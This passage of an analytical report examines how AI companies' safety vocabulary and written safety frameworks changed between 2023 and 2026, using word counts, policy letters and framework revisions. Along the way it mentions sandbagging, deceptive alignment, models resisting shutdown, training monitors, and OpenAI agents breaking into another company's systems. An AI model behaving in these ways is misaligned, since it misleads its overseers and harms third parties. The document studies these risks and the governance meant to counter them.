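This is the neatest replacement of safety words with security words in any of the companies' submissions, and the Forum used very little of the innovation vocabulary alongside it. It did not ask for relief from state laws or complain about burdensome rules. It asked the government to keep supporting NIST, to build testing facilities at places such as Sandia National Laboratories, and to work with foreign institutes, including Britain's. In support, it cited in a footnote an order on AI that Trump had signed in 2019.

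A joint body can only publish what all its members will accept, so its wording shows roughly what six competitors could agree on. The document included misuse by terrorists and hackers but not loss of control, even though Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all written about loss of control elsewhere. Meta's narrower view of the risks might explain the omission just as well as the change of government does. The two texts are also twenty months apart, and the Forum may have begun to describe itself differently before Trump returned to office.

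The table compares an earlier and a later phrase from each organisation, and shows whether the later one came before or after Vance's speech of 11 February 2025. A phrase that came before the speech may still have come after Trump's order of 23 January.

| Company or body | Earlier phrase | Later phrase | Date of later phrase | Before or after the speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (principles) | "AI applications we will not pursue" (2018) | "Bold innovation" | 4 February 2025 | Before |
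| Google (policy advice) | "a collective-action problem" | "disproportionate attention to the risks" | 13 March 2025 | After |
| Microsoft | "the practice of responsible AI" (2024) | "rapidly support American AI around the world" | January 2025 | Before |
| Meta | "science fiction scenarios" (2024) | "novel safety concerns" | July 2025 | After, and towards safety |
| xAI | "loss of control of our civilization" (letter signed by Musk, 2023) | "supports AI safety", but some rules are "profoundly detrimental to innovation" | July 2025 | After, with safety kept |
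| Frontier Model Forum | "safe and responsible development" (2023) | "secure development and deployment" | 14 March 2025 | After |
| OpenAI | Regulation is "essential" (2023) | "freedom of intelligence" | 13 March 2025 | After |
| Anthropic | A threat to "humanity as a whole" (2023) | "dominance and leadership" | 6 March 2025 | After |

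## How large is the shift when it is measured, and what explains it?

Quotations show that a company used a phrase, but measuring the shift requires counting how often. The longest series of counts covers only OpenAI. For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo collected 424 articles that OpenAI had posted on its website's news and research pages between December 2015 and July 2025. They counted a set of words by year, treating "safe", "safety" and "safely" as one word and excluding footnotes and references.

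### OpenAI's website

The table gives their counts for seven of the words. The "2025, full-year estimate" column multiplies the count up to July by 12/7, which assumes that OpenAI kept using each word at the same rate for the rest of the year.

| Word | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July | 2025, full-year estimate | Estimate against 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 384 | 687 | 322 | 552 | −20% |
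| Risk | 203 | 386 | 199 | 341 | −12% |
| Alignment | 37 | 40 | 18 | 31 | −23% |
| Governance | 33 | 18 | 5 | 9 | −52% |
| Policy | 92 | 122 | 57 | 98 | −20% |
| Trustworthy | 32 | 51 | 24 | 41 | −19% |
| Responsible | 50 | 28 | 37 | 63 | +127% |

On this estimate, OpenAI used "safe" and "safety" about a fifth less in 2025 than in 2024, but 44 per cent more than in 2023, the year of the extinction statement. The fall is modest for a company reputed to have stopped talking about safety.

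Even the modest fall is uncertain. Wilfley and colleagues do not say which day in July their collection ends. If it ends at the start of the month, the right multiplier is two, and the drop shrinks to 6 per cent. OpenAI also posts unevenly, because a model launch brings several articles about testing at once.

A bigger problem is that the counts aren't adjusted for how many articles OpenAI published or how long they were. "Policy" and "trustworthy" fell by almost exactly as much as "safe", about a fifth. A retreat from safety wouldn't obviously explain the drop in "policy", but publishing a fifth less text would explain all three drops, even if OpenAI wrote about safety at the same rate as before.

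Another measure in the same study moves the other way. OpenAI tagged 13 news posts "Safety" in 2023, 10 in 2024 and 11 by the middle of 2025, already more than in all of 2024. But the tags are not very reliable, because OpenAI has changed some of them after publication. Wilfley and colleagues found that it had moved one well-known post from "Safety & Alignment" to "Safety".

The real decline was in the word "governance". Its count fell by almost half in 2024, while the count for "safe" rose by 79 per cent. By mid-2025 "governance" had almost disappeared. So OpenAI was already writing less about who should oversee AI while Biden was still president. The counts are small, though, and one long post could account for much of the 2023 figure.

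None of these counts show what OpenAI meant by "safety". A post about protecting children and a warning about superintelligence add to the same total. By mid-2025 the word often appeared in phrases such as "safety check" and "safety testing", which could concern almost any hazard. The yearly figures also leave out "security", "innovation" and "China", so they don't show whether other language became more common as safety language declined.

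Wilfley and colleagues were mainly interested in the word "ethics". They found it or a related term in only 16 of the 424 articles, and they argue that OpenAI absorbed ethical questions into the more technical language of safety and alignment, which pushed justice and social harm aside. In their account, the language of safety had narrowed the discussion well before 2025, so someone who shares their view will not much regret that the word "safety" is used less.

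### Fourteen texts by executives and investors

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, studied more people but far fewer texts. He listed 19 executives and investors with power over how AI develops, then chose two texts by each of the seven who had written most about it. Four run AI businesses: Altman, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mustafa Suleyman, who now heads Microsoft AI. The other three are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. The texts date from 2017 to 2025.

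Pérez-Urbina was looking for "techno-supremacy", an excessive trust in technology's ability to solve complicated social problems. He labelled individual sentences for or against it. A promise of utopia counts for the doctrine, for example, and a proposal to handle a risk through law counts against it. Each label carries one or two points, and he divided the totals by the length of the text to get points per thousand words. He then calculated two scores:

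- Adherence is the points for the doctrine minus the points against it.
- Balance is the smaller of the two totals divided by their sum. It runs from 0 for a wholly one-sided text to 0.5 for an even one.

Adherence rose between the earlier and later texts of five of the seven authors, and four of those five also became more one-sided. But the most enthusiastic texts in the corpus and the most critical ones, including Amodei's remarks at Bletchley and an essay by Suleyman on containing AI, all date from late 2023 onwards. Pérez-Urbina calls this polarisation, which fits the difference between companies better than an industry-wide change of view does.

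With two texts per person, the choice of texts matters a lot. Amodei's are a speech at a safety summit about Anthropic's safety policy and a long essay about the good that AI might do. They would differ in tone whatever the year. Pichai's are a 2020 article on why AI needs regulation and a 2025 post for the Paris summit about a "golden age of innovation". That post is the only one of the 14 texts from 2025. Pérez-Urbina himself warns that differences between texts may come from the occasion and the audience rather than a change of conviction.

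His scale also measures adherence to the doctrine rather than the use of safety vocabulary. Acknowledging a risk lowers the score by one point, and proposing a technological remedy raises it by two. A writer who warned about losing control of AI and then called for alignment research could end up with a higher score. In 13 of the 14 texts, the author acknowledged risks and then justified them or offered a way to manage them. The exception is Andreessen's manifesto, which acknowledges none. The 13 include texts from 2017 and 2018, so this pattern predates the change in Washington.

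Studies that reach into 2026 don't settle the question. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) compares one essay each by the heads of two leading developers and finds that the essays differ in style but share an underlying structure. Two essays can't show a trend, though. *Silent Revision* (2026) covers several companies, but it measures changes to their safety frameworks rather than to their language more broadly.

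### The letters to the White House

The drop in safety vocabulary is much easier to see in the companies' OSTP submissions. The next table is based on a hand count of the full letters from Lehane, writing for OpenAI, and from Anthropic, which sent its letter a week earlier. The count excludes web addresses and the outline of headings at the end of Anthropic's file, and it does not treat "cybersecurity" as "security".

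| Word | OpenAI, 15 pages | Anthropic, 10 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 3, including 1 in an institute's name | 3, all in the names of institutes or a report |
| Security | 41 | 48, including 6 in names |
| Innovation, innovations | 16 | 1 |
| Catastrophic | 0 | 0 |
| Alignment | 0 | 0 |
| China, PRC or CCP | 34 | 4 |

OpenAI's total rises to six if the first row also includes "safe" and "safely", which Wilfley and colleagues counted for the website. One of the additions refers to technical standards "that help keep AI safe for everyone", which is about as close as the letter gets to the language of 2023. By contrast, Tech Brew (2025) counted 22 uses of "freedom".

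Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reported at the time that "safety" appeared once each in OpenAI's and Google's submissions and not at all in Meta's. Its count for OpenAI is too low.

The two letters leave out similar things but replace them with different language. Anthropic used "security" about four times a page, even excluding names such as the Social Security Administration, while OpenAI used it fewer than three times a page. OpenAI used "innovation" 16 times and Anthropic used it once. OpenAI also referred to China, the PRC or the CCP more than eight times as often as Anthropic. Yet Anthropic was the company asking for tighter controls on chips, so counting mentions of China is evidently a bad way to measure how tough a policy a company wants.

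These figures cover only one moment. Neither company had answered the same question from the same office in 2023, so the figures can't be used to calculate how much either had cut its safety vocabulary. OSTP had also asked about dominance and burdensome rules, which steered the answers toward those subjects.

In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read the submissions more broadly and reached a similar result. They concluded that advocacy for safety was "largely absent" from the industry's responses, with Anthropic a notable exception. They read 45 responses closely, 16 of them from large technology companies, and had a language model sort the full set of 10,068, discarding 485 that lacked policy content. The two models they tried for the sorting agreed on about 99 per cent of the institution types but only about 85 per cent of the political outlooks, so the labels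 for outlook are fairly rough.

### What each explanation predicts

OpenAI used safety words almost as often on its website in 2025 as in 2024, and perhaps just as often per page, but both it and Anthropic nearly eliminated them from their letters to the White House. At least five explanations have different implications for when the wording should have changed and for which readers.

| Explanation | When the wording should change | For which readers |
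|---|---|---|
| Adaptation to a political audience | Around Trump's election and return to office | Mostly officials in Washington |
| Competition with China | As Chinese developers catch up, and sharply after DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 | Everyone |
| Commercial and legal pressure | Whenever costly rules or lawsuits threaten, including under Biden | Legislators, regulators and courts |
| Changed beliefs | At any time, probably gradually | Everyone, including engineers |
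| Translation of the same concerns | With the change of government | Officials, who would still receive the old requests in new words |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. For example, a company might adapt its words to its audience for commercial reasons. Translation is also a form of adaptation, one that keeps the substance the same.

### Dates

Google's revision of its principles, Brad Smith's January essay for Microsoft and much of OpenAI's change came before Vance's speech in Paris on 11 February 2025, so they cannot be responses to it. OpenAI published a post on its approach to AI and national security on 24 October 2024, twelve days before the presidential election. Altman shifted faster than any other author Pérez-Urbina studied, from a moderately enthusiastic newspaper article in July 2024 to an extremely enthusiastic essay that September. The July article was already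 about whether democratic or authoritarian countries would control AI.

People in Washington were using this vocabulary even earlier. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, quotes speakers who defended innovation as an American value and warned against adopting Chinese-style rules. Companies that wrote about leadership and China in 2025 were using arguments that senators had already heard at those hearings.

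However, the companies could have anticipated Trump's return to office. Platformer recalled that his campaign platform had attacked Biden's order for imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI development, and a prudent lobbyist might have started preparing for a change of government in the summer of 2024. A shift that began before the speech was therefore not caused by it, but could still have been political. Anticipation of a Trump win is a much weaker explanation for the Senate hearings of 2023, or for OpenAI's falling use of "governance" in a year when nobody knew who would win.

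The dates also count against DeepSeek as the cause of the shift. R1 came out three months after OpenAI's post on national security and six months after Altman's article on democracies and authoritarian states. DeepSeek did give the companies a vivid example to cite, and OpenAI named it eight times in its letter, while Anthropic named it twice. But Platformer pointed out that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek's success to argue for policies they had wanted before DeepSeek became well known. OpenAI wanted the right to train on copyrighted material, and Meta wanted the freedom to publish its models, which it now called "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China".

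Competition with China in general fits the dates better than the shock of DeepSeek does. It explains why the companies wrote about a race, but not why they left out loss of control. A company that fears China can also fear its own models, and Amodei raised both fears in a single statement in Paris.

### Readers

OpenAI's letter never used the word "alignment", but the company was still using safety language elsewhere. It used the word 18 times on its website in the first seven months of 2025. On 15 April, about a month after the letter, it also announced an update to its safety framework, which Wilfley and colleagues cite as an example of OpenAI giving prominence to catastrophic risk. The comparison between the website and the letter is rough, because the website holds far more text and covers other subjects.

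OpenAI had been varying its words by audience for years. Wilfley and colleagues found "ethics" or a related term in 31 of 180 OpenAI research publications (17 per cent) and in 4 per cent of the web articles. Two of the three papers that used such terms most had co-authors from outside the company. The difference between papers and web articles is what one would expect if authors write for their readers, and Trump's return does not explain it.

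Anthropic published the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 and wrote to the White House ten days later. In the letter, it cited the card only for the finding about biological weapons and called its joint checks with the American and British institutes "voluntary security exercises". It left out Amodei's warning in Paris about deceptive models, just as Google left deceptive alignment out of its submission.

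All this counts against the explanation that the companies' leaders stopped worrying about catastrophic risk. If they had, they would have had less reason to keep writing about it for other audiences, and the change in language would probably not have appeared mainly in letters to the White House. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the companies had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and a company can keep a promise after losing interest in the reason for it. Leaders might also have changed their minds about something narrower, such as how dangerous it would be for a Chinese company to get ahead.

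Pérez-Urbina suggests a backlash as another cause, arguing that the dominance of safety talk in early 2023 drove executives to dismiss it. He notes that 18 of the 19 leaders he studied did not sign that March's open letter calling for a pause in AI development. This is weak evidence, because declining to support a pause did not mean rejecting the risk. At least five of the 18, including Altman and Amodei, signed the extinction statement two months later. The backlash is easier to see in Andreessen's manifesto, but he invests in AI companies and does not run a frontier developer.

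### Money and rules

The audience alone can't explain the missing words either, because other respondents used them in answering the same White House request, despite its emphasis on dominance. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, analysed about 755 comments from organisations and found them split between those that shared the administration's focus on innovation and those that wanted more federal guardrails. Carvão and colleagues found that civil society groups put safety, harm and trust near the centre of their responses.

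Frontier developers had more to lose by irritating the administration than a university or a civil liberties group did. They wanted government contracts, electricity, favourable copyright rules and, in OpenAI's case, protection from state laws, and they risked losing billions of dollars. Commercial interest helps explain why they adapted to their political audience when so many other writers did not.

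*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the companies' submissions adopted the national security framing thoroughly, and that this framing turns policy choices with several legitimate answers into questions of national survival. OpenAI's copyright argument fits this description very well, because it presents the choice as either allowing training on any book or losing the race, which leaves no other policy to discuss.

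Anthropic doesn't fit this pattern well, because it used "security" more often per word than OpenAI, yet asked for stricter export controls and raised the possibility of compulsory tests. Companies evidently could use the language of security to request rules as well as to resist them. In these two letters, "innovation" is a better clue to a company's position on regulation. OpenAI used the word 16 times and wanted relief from state regulation, while Anthropic used it once and did not ask for such relief. Two letters are far too few to generalize from.

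Fear of lawsuits explains even less of the shift. A company's lawyers might well object to the word "catastrophic" in a policy paper, since a plaintiff could quote it. But they should object much more to a system card, which names the product and dates the finding. Yet Anthropic published its worrying biological results and then repeated them in a letter it approved for public release.

### Was it the same concern in other words?

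Casey Newton of Platformer thought that Anthropic was presenting the risks of AI as matters of national security to make them easier to accept. He compared the company to a dog owner "hiding a pill inside a spoonful of peanut butter". Newton disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, so his generous reading deserves some caution, although the text of the letter supports him on biological weapons.

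The study by Carvão and colleagues offers some independent support. They defined a safety advocate as someone who prioritises long-term and catastrophic risks, and gave "AI safety", "existential harm" and "AI alignment" as typical phrases. Anthropic's letter used those phrases only in the names of institutes and a report. They still singled out Anthropic as the exception in an industry that had mostly stopped advocating safety, so informed readers could recognise the concern without the usual words. But the boundary was blurry for them too, since their instructions to the language model list "containment" as a typical phrase of both safety advocates and "national security hawks".

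An official with no background in the subject could have acted on Anthropic's request for tests of biological and cyber capabilities, but neither letter contained a comparably clear request about loss of control. Translation is a good explanation for how Anthropic's letter treated biological misuse, but a poor one for how either letter treated loss of control.

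## Did the companies' written safety commitments become weaker?

On 15 April 2025, a month after Lehane's letter to the White House, OpenAI published the second version of its safety framework. The first, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), described how the company would "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against catastrophic risks". The second, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is about "new risks of severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The new term is milder, but the threshold is still very high, since most people would call harm on that scale a catastrophe.

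OpenAI's current duties matter more than the new term. In April, the company loosened some duties, tightened others and moved others to a different heading without changing them.

### OpenAI replaces a score with a judgement

Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It then rated the model again with safeguards in place. It could release the model only if the second rating was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

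OpenAI dropped the second rating in 2025, calling it a "flawed approach". The criticism is fair, because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens will do badly on a pathogen test, and its score is weak evidence of what a patient attacker could get out of it.

OpenAI now tests a version of the model that almost never refuses. If the model reaches the High level, staff write a second report that matches each plausible route to severe harm with a safeguard and gives evidence that the safeguard works. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can do so without the group, although the board may reverse it.

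OpenAI's new framework takes a better approach to safeguards but makes a weaker promise. The company can release a High-capability model once it decides that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes these requirements as stronger. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch called the new structure more sensible but complained that the sections on safeguards give no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

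| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition for release | A rating of medium or lower with safeguards on | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Looser |
| Tests during training | At every doubling of effective compute (training effort, adjusted for better algorithms) | At a chosen checkpoint, if forecasts justify it | Looser |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Removed | Looser |
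| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Studied, but no longer tracked | Looser |
| Self-copying and long autonomous action | Tracked as part of autonomy | Studied, but no longer tracked | Looser |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked as part of autonomy | Tracked as its own category | Reorganised |
| Misaligned models | Barely mentioned | A separate set of safeguards, some of which apply before large-scale internal use | Tighter |
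| Critical capabilities | No further development unless safeguards bring the rating down | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | About the same |
| A rival's unsafe release | No provision | OpenAI may lower its own requirements | Looser |
| Safety drills | Recommended every year | Given lower priority | Looser |

Most of the changes loosen a commitment, but some matter more than others. OpenAI did not use the word "alignment" in its March letter, but a month later it published a table of ways to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. OpenAI could show that the model cannot act alone for long enough to cause such harm, that other systems would catch it, or that it has no access to anything it could damage. If a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI must have such safeguards before using it widely inside the company, even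 if it never releases the model to customers. AI Lab Watch judged this much better than the single "extremely frustrating sentence" on alignment in the old framework, but still thought the proposed safeguards were inadequate.

OpenAI also said it would study "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on a test than it would in real use. If OpenAI suspects sandbagging, it is supposed to find a test that overcomes the problem or assume the worst plausible result.

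### Persuasion and the rival clause

OpenAI used five new criteria to remove persuasion from the risks it tracks. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, and that it would address persuasion through its ban on using its products for political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations. Fortune (2025) wrote that testing models for their potential to spread disinformation and undermine democracy had gone from mandatory to voluntary.

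There is a reasonable case for the removal, since persuasive chatbots are not necessarily dangerous. Fortune cited research from Cornell and MIT in which talking to one led people to question conspiracy theories. But the last criterion works much better for pathogens than for political persuasion. A model that slowly distorted what millions of people believe would do no immediate harm, and someone could always claim that society still had time to respond.

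The clause about rivals attracted more criticism. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The framework itself is stricter. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It must also conclude that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, say publicly that it is lowering them, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

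These conditions are real limits, but the one about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Once a rival has released a dangerous model, the risk added by any other single company looks small. If every developer had such a clause, the least careful one would effectively set the standard, and the others would only have to stay somewhat above it.

Anthropic had already included an escape clause similar to OpenAI's in the second version of its policy, in October 2024, before Trump's election.

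### OpenAI's rewriting in 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its safety framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, after its agents had broken into another company's systems and a model called Astra had shown signs of reaching the Critical level. Most of the framework dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

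Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI made both judgements under the Preparedness Framework and did not mention a new version. It had only "expected" to finish an update first, so it did not break a promise, but it assessed its most dangerous model so far under a framework it had itself called incomplete.

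The new rules that OpenAI announced in August are much more specific than anything in the 2025 framework. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it listed the following requirements, among others:

- OpenAI must run code written by its models in stronger isolation, so that one breach does not by itself open a path to the internet or to other internal networks.
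- Automated monitors must watch all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, uses tools. Previously OpenAI had monitored only the work it considered riskiest.
- If the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

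OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored, which is a lot for a company short of chips. All three rules tighten its duties, and they apply to training, whereas the older framework dealt mostly with release. An outsider with access to the logs could also check whether staff met a 30-minute limit, but nobody can check whether they met a standard like "sufficiently minimize". But OpenAI published these rules in a blog post, so it can change its practice without the review it promised for changes to the framework.

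OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, kept the focus on training and arranged the company's safeguards by stage. OpenAI isolates models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely once staff use them, and guards against both misuse and misalignment after release.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made the strongest promise in any of these documents. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains.

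The two revisions of 2025 were small. In March Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help a state's weapons programme and split its threshold for automated AI research in two, which mostly reorganised the policy. In May it narrowed the security standard for its third level so that it no longer required protecting model weights against some employees with access to the systems that handle them. This clearly loosened the standard. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The revised text alone doesn't show whether Anthropic had found a mistake in the requirement or had realised it was going to fail it.

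The large change came in version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause | No pause if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor | Looser |
| Safeguards for more dangerous models | Requirements for Anthropic | Recommendations for the whole industry | Looser |
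| Plans for future safety work | No comparable document | A published Frontier Safety Roadmap | Tighter, though Anthropic sets the goals |
| Accounts of risk | Reports tied to capability thresholds | Regular Risk Reports on its models and their safeguards | Tighter |
| Outside review | Advice from experts | A formal procedure for reviewing Risk Reports | Tighter |

The new Risk Reports are useful because Anthropic must estimate in them how much danger remains, whether or not the model has crossed a threshold. Under the old policy, Anthropic mainly had to establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a model just below it could avoid the stricter safeguards. Anthropic may redact parts of a Risk Report before publishing it.

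A roadmap is a weaker tool, because missing a goal embarrasses the company but does not stop it from training models. The goals also vary in difficulty. In April Anthropic announced that it had met two of them, by finishing an internal report on how better data retention could improve its safeguards and by launching some "moonshot" research projects. Launching projects is not very hard, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

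Anthropic lists four further versions of the policy by July 2026. Version 3.2 let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. This partly addressed the risk that Anthropic would pick friendly reviewers.

### Was the old promise unworkable?

Anthropic gave three main reasons for dropping the promise. First, testing had not produced clear answers about whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results did not persuade outsiders that the danger was real. Second, in a political climate hostile to regulation, governments had not followed with rules for all companies. Third, without government help, a single company probably could not meet the highest security requirements, which were meant to protect model weights against the best-resourced states.

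By citing the political climate as a reason, Anthropic tied the change in its policy to the turn in Washington more directly than the companies' letters to the White House did. But it was complaining about the lack of rules, and did not say that officials had asked it to weaken its policy.

The employee who led the rewriting defended it more frankly in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. He had pushed for the change for about a year, and thought some of the old requirements had distorted Anthropic's safety work. He also conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast" and would pause even if nobody else did. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

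Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any such promise by an AI company worthless. He also described a wider worry that if Anthropic can't make this commitment, no one else has a reason to make it.

Some of Anthropic's defence is convincing. If a company has to stop training because it cannot keep out a foreign intelligence service, while rivals with worse security carry on, its pause may not make anyone safer. A promise that nobody expects the company to keep is also harmful, because legislators may rely on it.

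But a promise to pause matters only when a developer has strong reasons not to, and those reasons are strongest when rivals are close behind. Anthropic removed the duty to pause in that situation. If every developer adopted the new condition, none would have to stop in a close race, however dangerous their models had become, because none would have a significant lead. The new promise is therefore weaker, although Anthropic's difficulties explain why it made the change.

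Anthropic could have kept a narrower commitment that barred it from ever releasing a model above a certain level without specified safeguards, for example, but still allowed it to train one. The difficulty of protecting model weights against spies is a good reason to revise a security standard, but a much weaker reason to make a pause depend on the company's position relative to its competitors.

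OpenAI defended its 2025 changes on more technical grounds, saying that the "low" and "medium" ratings had played no part in its work and that the old test of safeguards did not measure what it was supposed to. These points support replacing the old method, but they don't explain why OpenAI needed a clause about rivals or why it should test less often during training.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind mostly moved in the other direction. It added deceptive alignment to its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025 and harmful manipulation in the third version that September. Harmful manipulation covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had removed persuasion, much the same hazard, from its own framework in April, so the two companies reached opposite conclusions about whether a framework could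 deal with it.

Google also extended the framework to models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. It had previously reviewed a dangerous model's safety case (a structured argument that the risks are acceptable) before public release, and it now planned to do so before large-scale internal use too, if the model was capable enough at AI research. These additions widened Google's commitments. However, Google also had a version of the rival clause, having written in February that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

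Under its framework of February 2025, Meta would stop developing a model that could uniquely enable one of the catastrophic outcomes the framework listed. If a model would only make such an outcome significantly more likely, Meta would not release it until it had reduced the risk. The word "uniquely" greatly narrows the commitment to stop development, because a developer can often argue that a determined attacker had some other way to succeed. Meta has since replaced this document with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which also covers loss of control.

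xAI missed its own deadline for turning its February draft into a final framework, which came out in August 2025. It set unusually precise limits. For loss of control, xAI would deploy a model if it lied in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The number is easy to check, which is more than can be said for most of these documents, but it is a very low standard. A model could lie 49 per cent of the time and pass. It is also doubtful whether a test of honesty in conversation can show that people would be able to stop a model that was acting on its own.

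### How outsiders rated the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risks, has several times asked a panel of independent experts to grade AI companies. The panel reviews published documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The overall grade combines grades for safety frameworks and for other subjects, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance.

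| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

All five companies got better grades at the end of 2025 than a year earlier, while several of them stopped using safety vocabulary in Washington. The institute changed its indicators and some of its experts between editions, so small changes in the grades don't mean much. Meta's improvement is easier to explain, because it had not published a framework at the time of the first edition. The grades don't reflect Anthropic's decision to drop its pause.

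SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates the companies' frameworks and how well the companies manage risk. It lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 after Anthropic revised its framework in October 2024, before the change of government, because the revision replaced precise thresholds with vaguer descriptions. In July 2025, using a new method, SaferAI gave Anthropic 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. The two sets of scores are not comparable, so they can't show whether the frameworks improved between those dates.

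### What the law now requires

Some of these duties were once voluntary but have been required by law since 2025. GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union.

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with binding duties in the AI Act. Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, developers of the most capable models agree to write a framework, assess four specified risks (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and report to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code, and xAI signed only this chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

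METR (2025) published a template, drawn mainly from the chapter, for companies that need to write such a framework. It includes sections on how a company decides whether a risk is acceptable and when it expects its models to reach the next risk tier. The companies still choose the tiers, but a signatory that finds a risk unacceptable by its own criteria has to act, if necessary by withholding the model from the European market. This restores a little of what Anthropic gave up in 2026, at least for releases in Europe.

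In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices meet Californian and European rules. It has risk tiers for loss of control and for harmful manipulation. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion thirteen months earlier, but European rules led it to add harmful manipulation, a very similar category. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach, so its main internal process now covers fewer dangers than the document it wrote for regulators.

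OpenAI's document for regulators also sets a far lower threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework. It covers any single incident that could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

These figures closely follow California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish frameworks, follow them, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If they materially change a framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, a trivial sum for a frontier developer, although a finding that it had misled the public would do it more harm.

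SB 53 does not stop a company from weakening its framework, and may encourage it to. A company that broke an ambitious promise before 2026 risked only its reputation, but now it also risks a fine, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise less. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause less than two months after the law took effect. It did not cite the law, and the reasons it gave are probably enough to explain the decision, but the incentive applies to every large developer.

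New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators originally wanted to ban the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. However, companies must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. An auditor can determine whether OpenAI's staff paused a training run within 30 minutes of an alert, or whether an xAI model lied in fewer than half of its tests. It is much harder to audit whether a company has "sufficiently" minimised a risk, and each company still chooses which kind of promise to make.

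## Did testing, disclosure and release decisions change?

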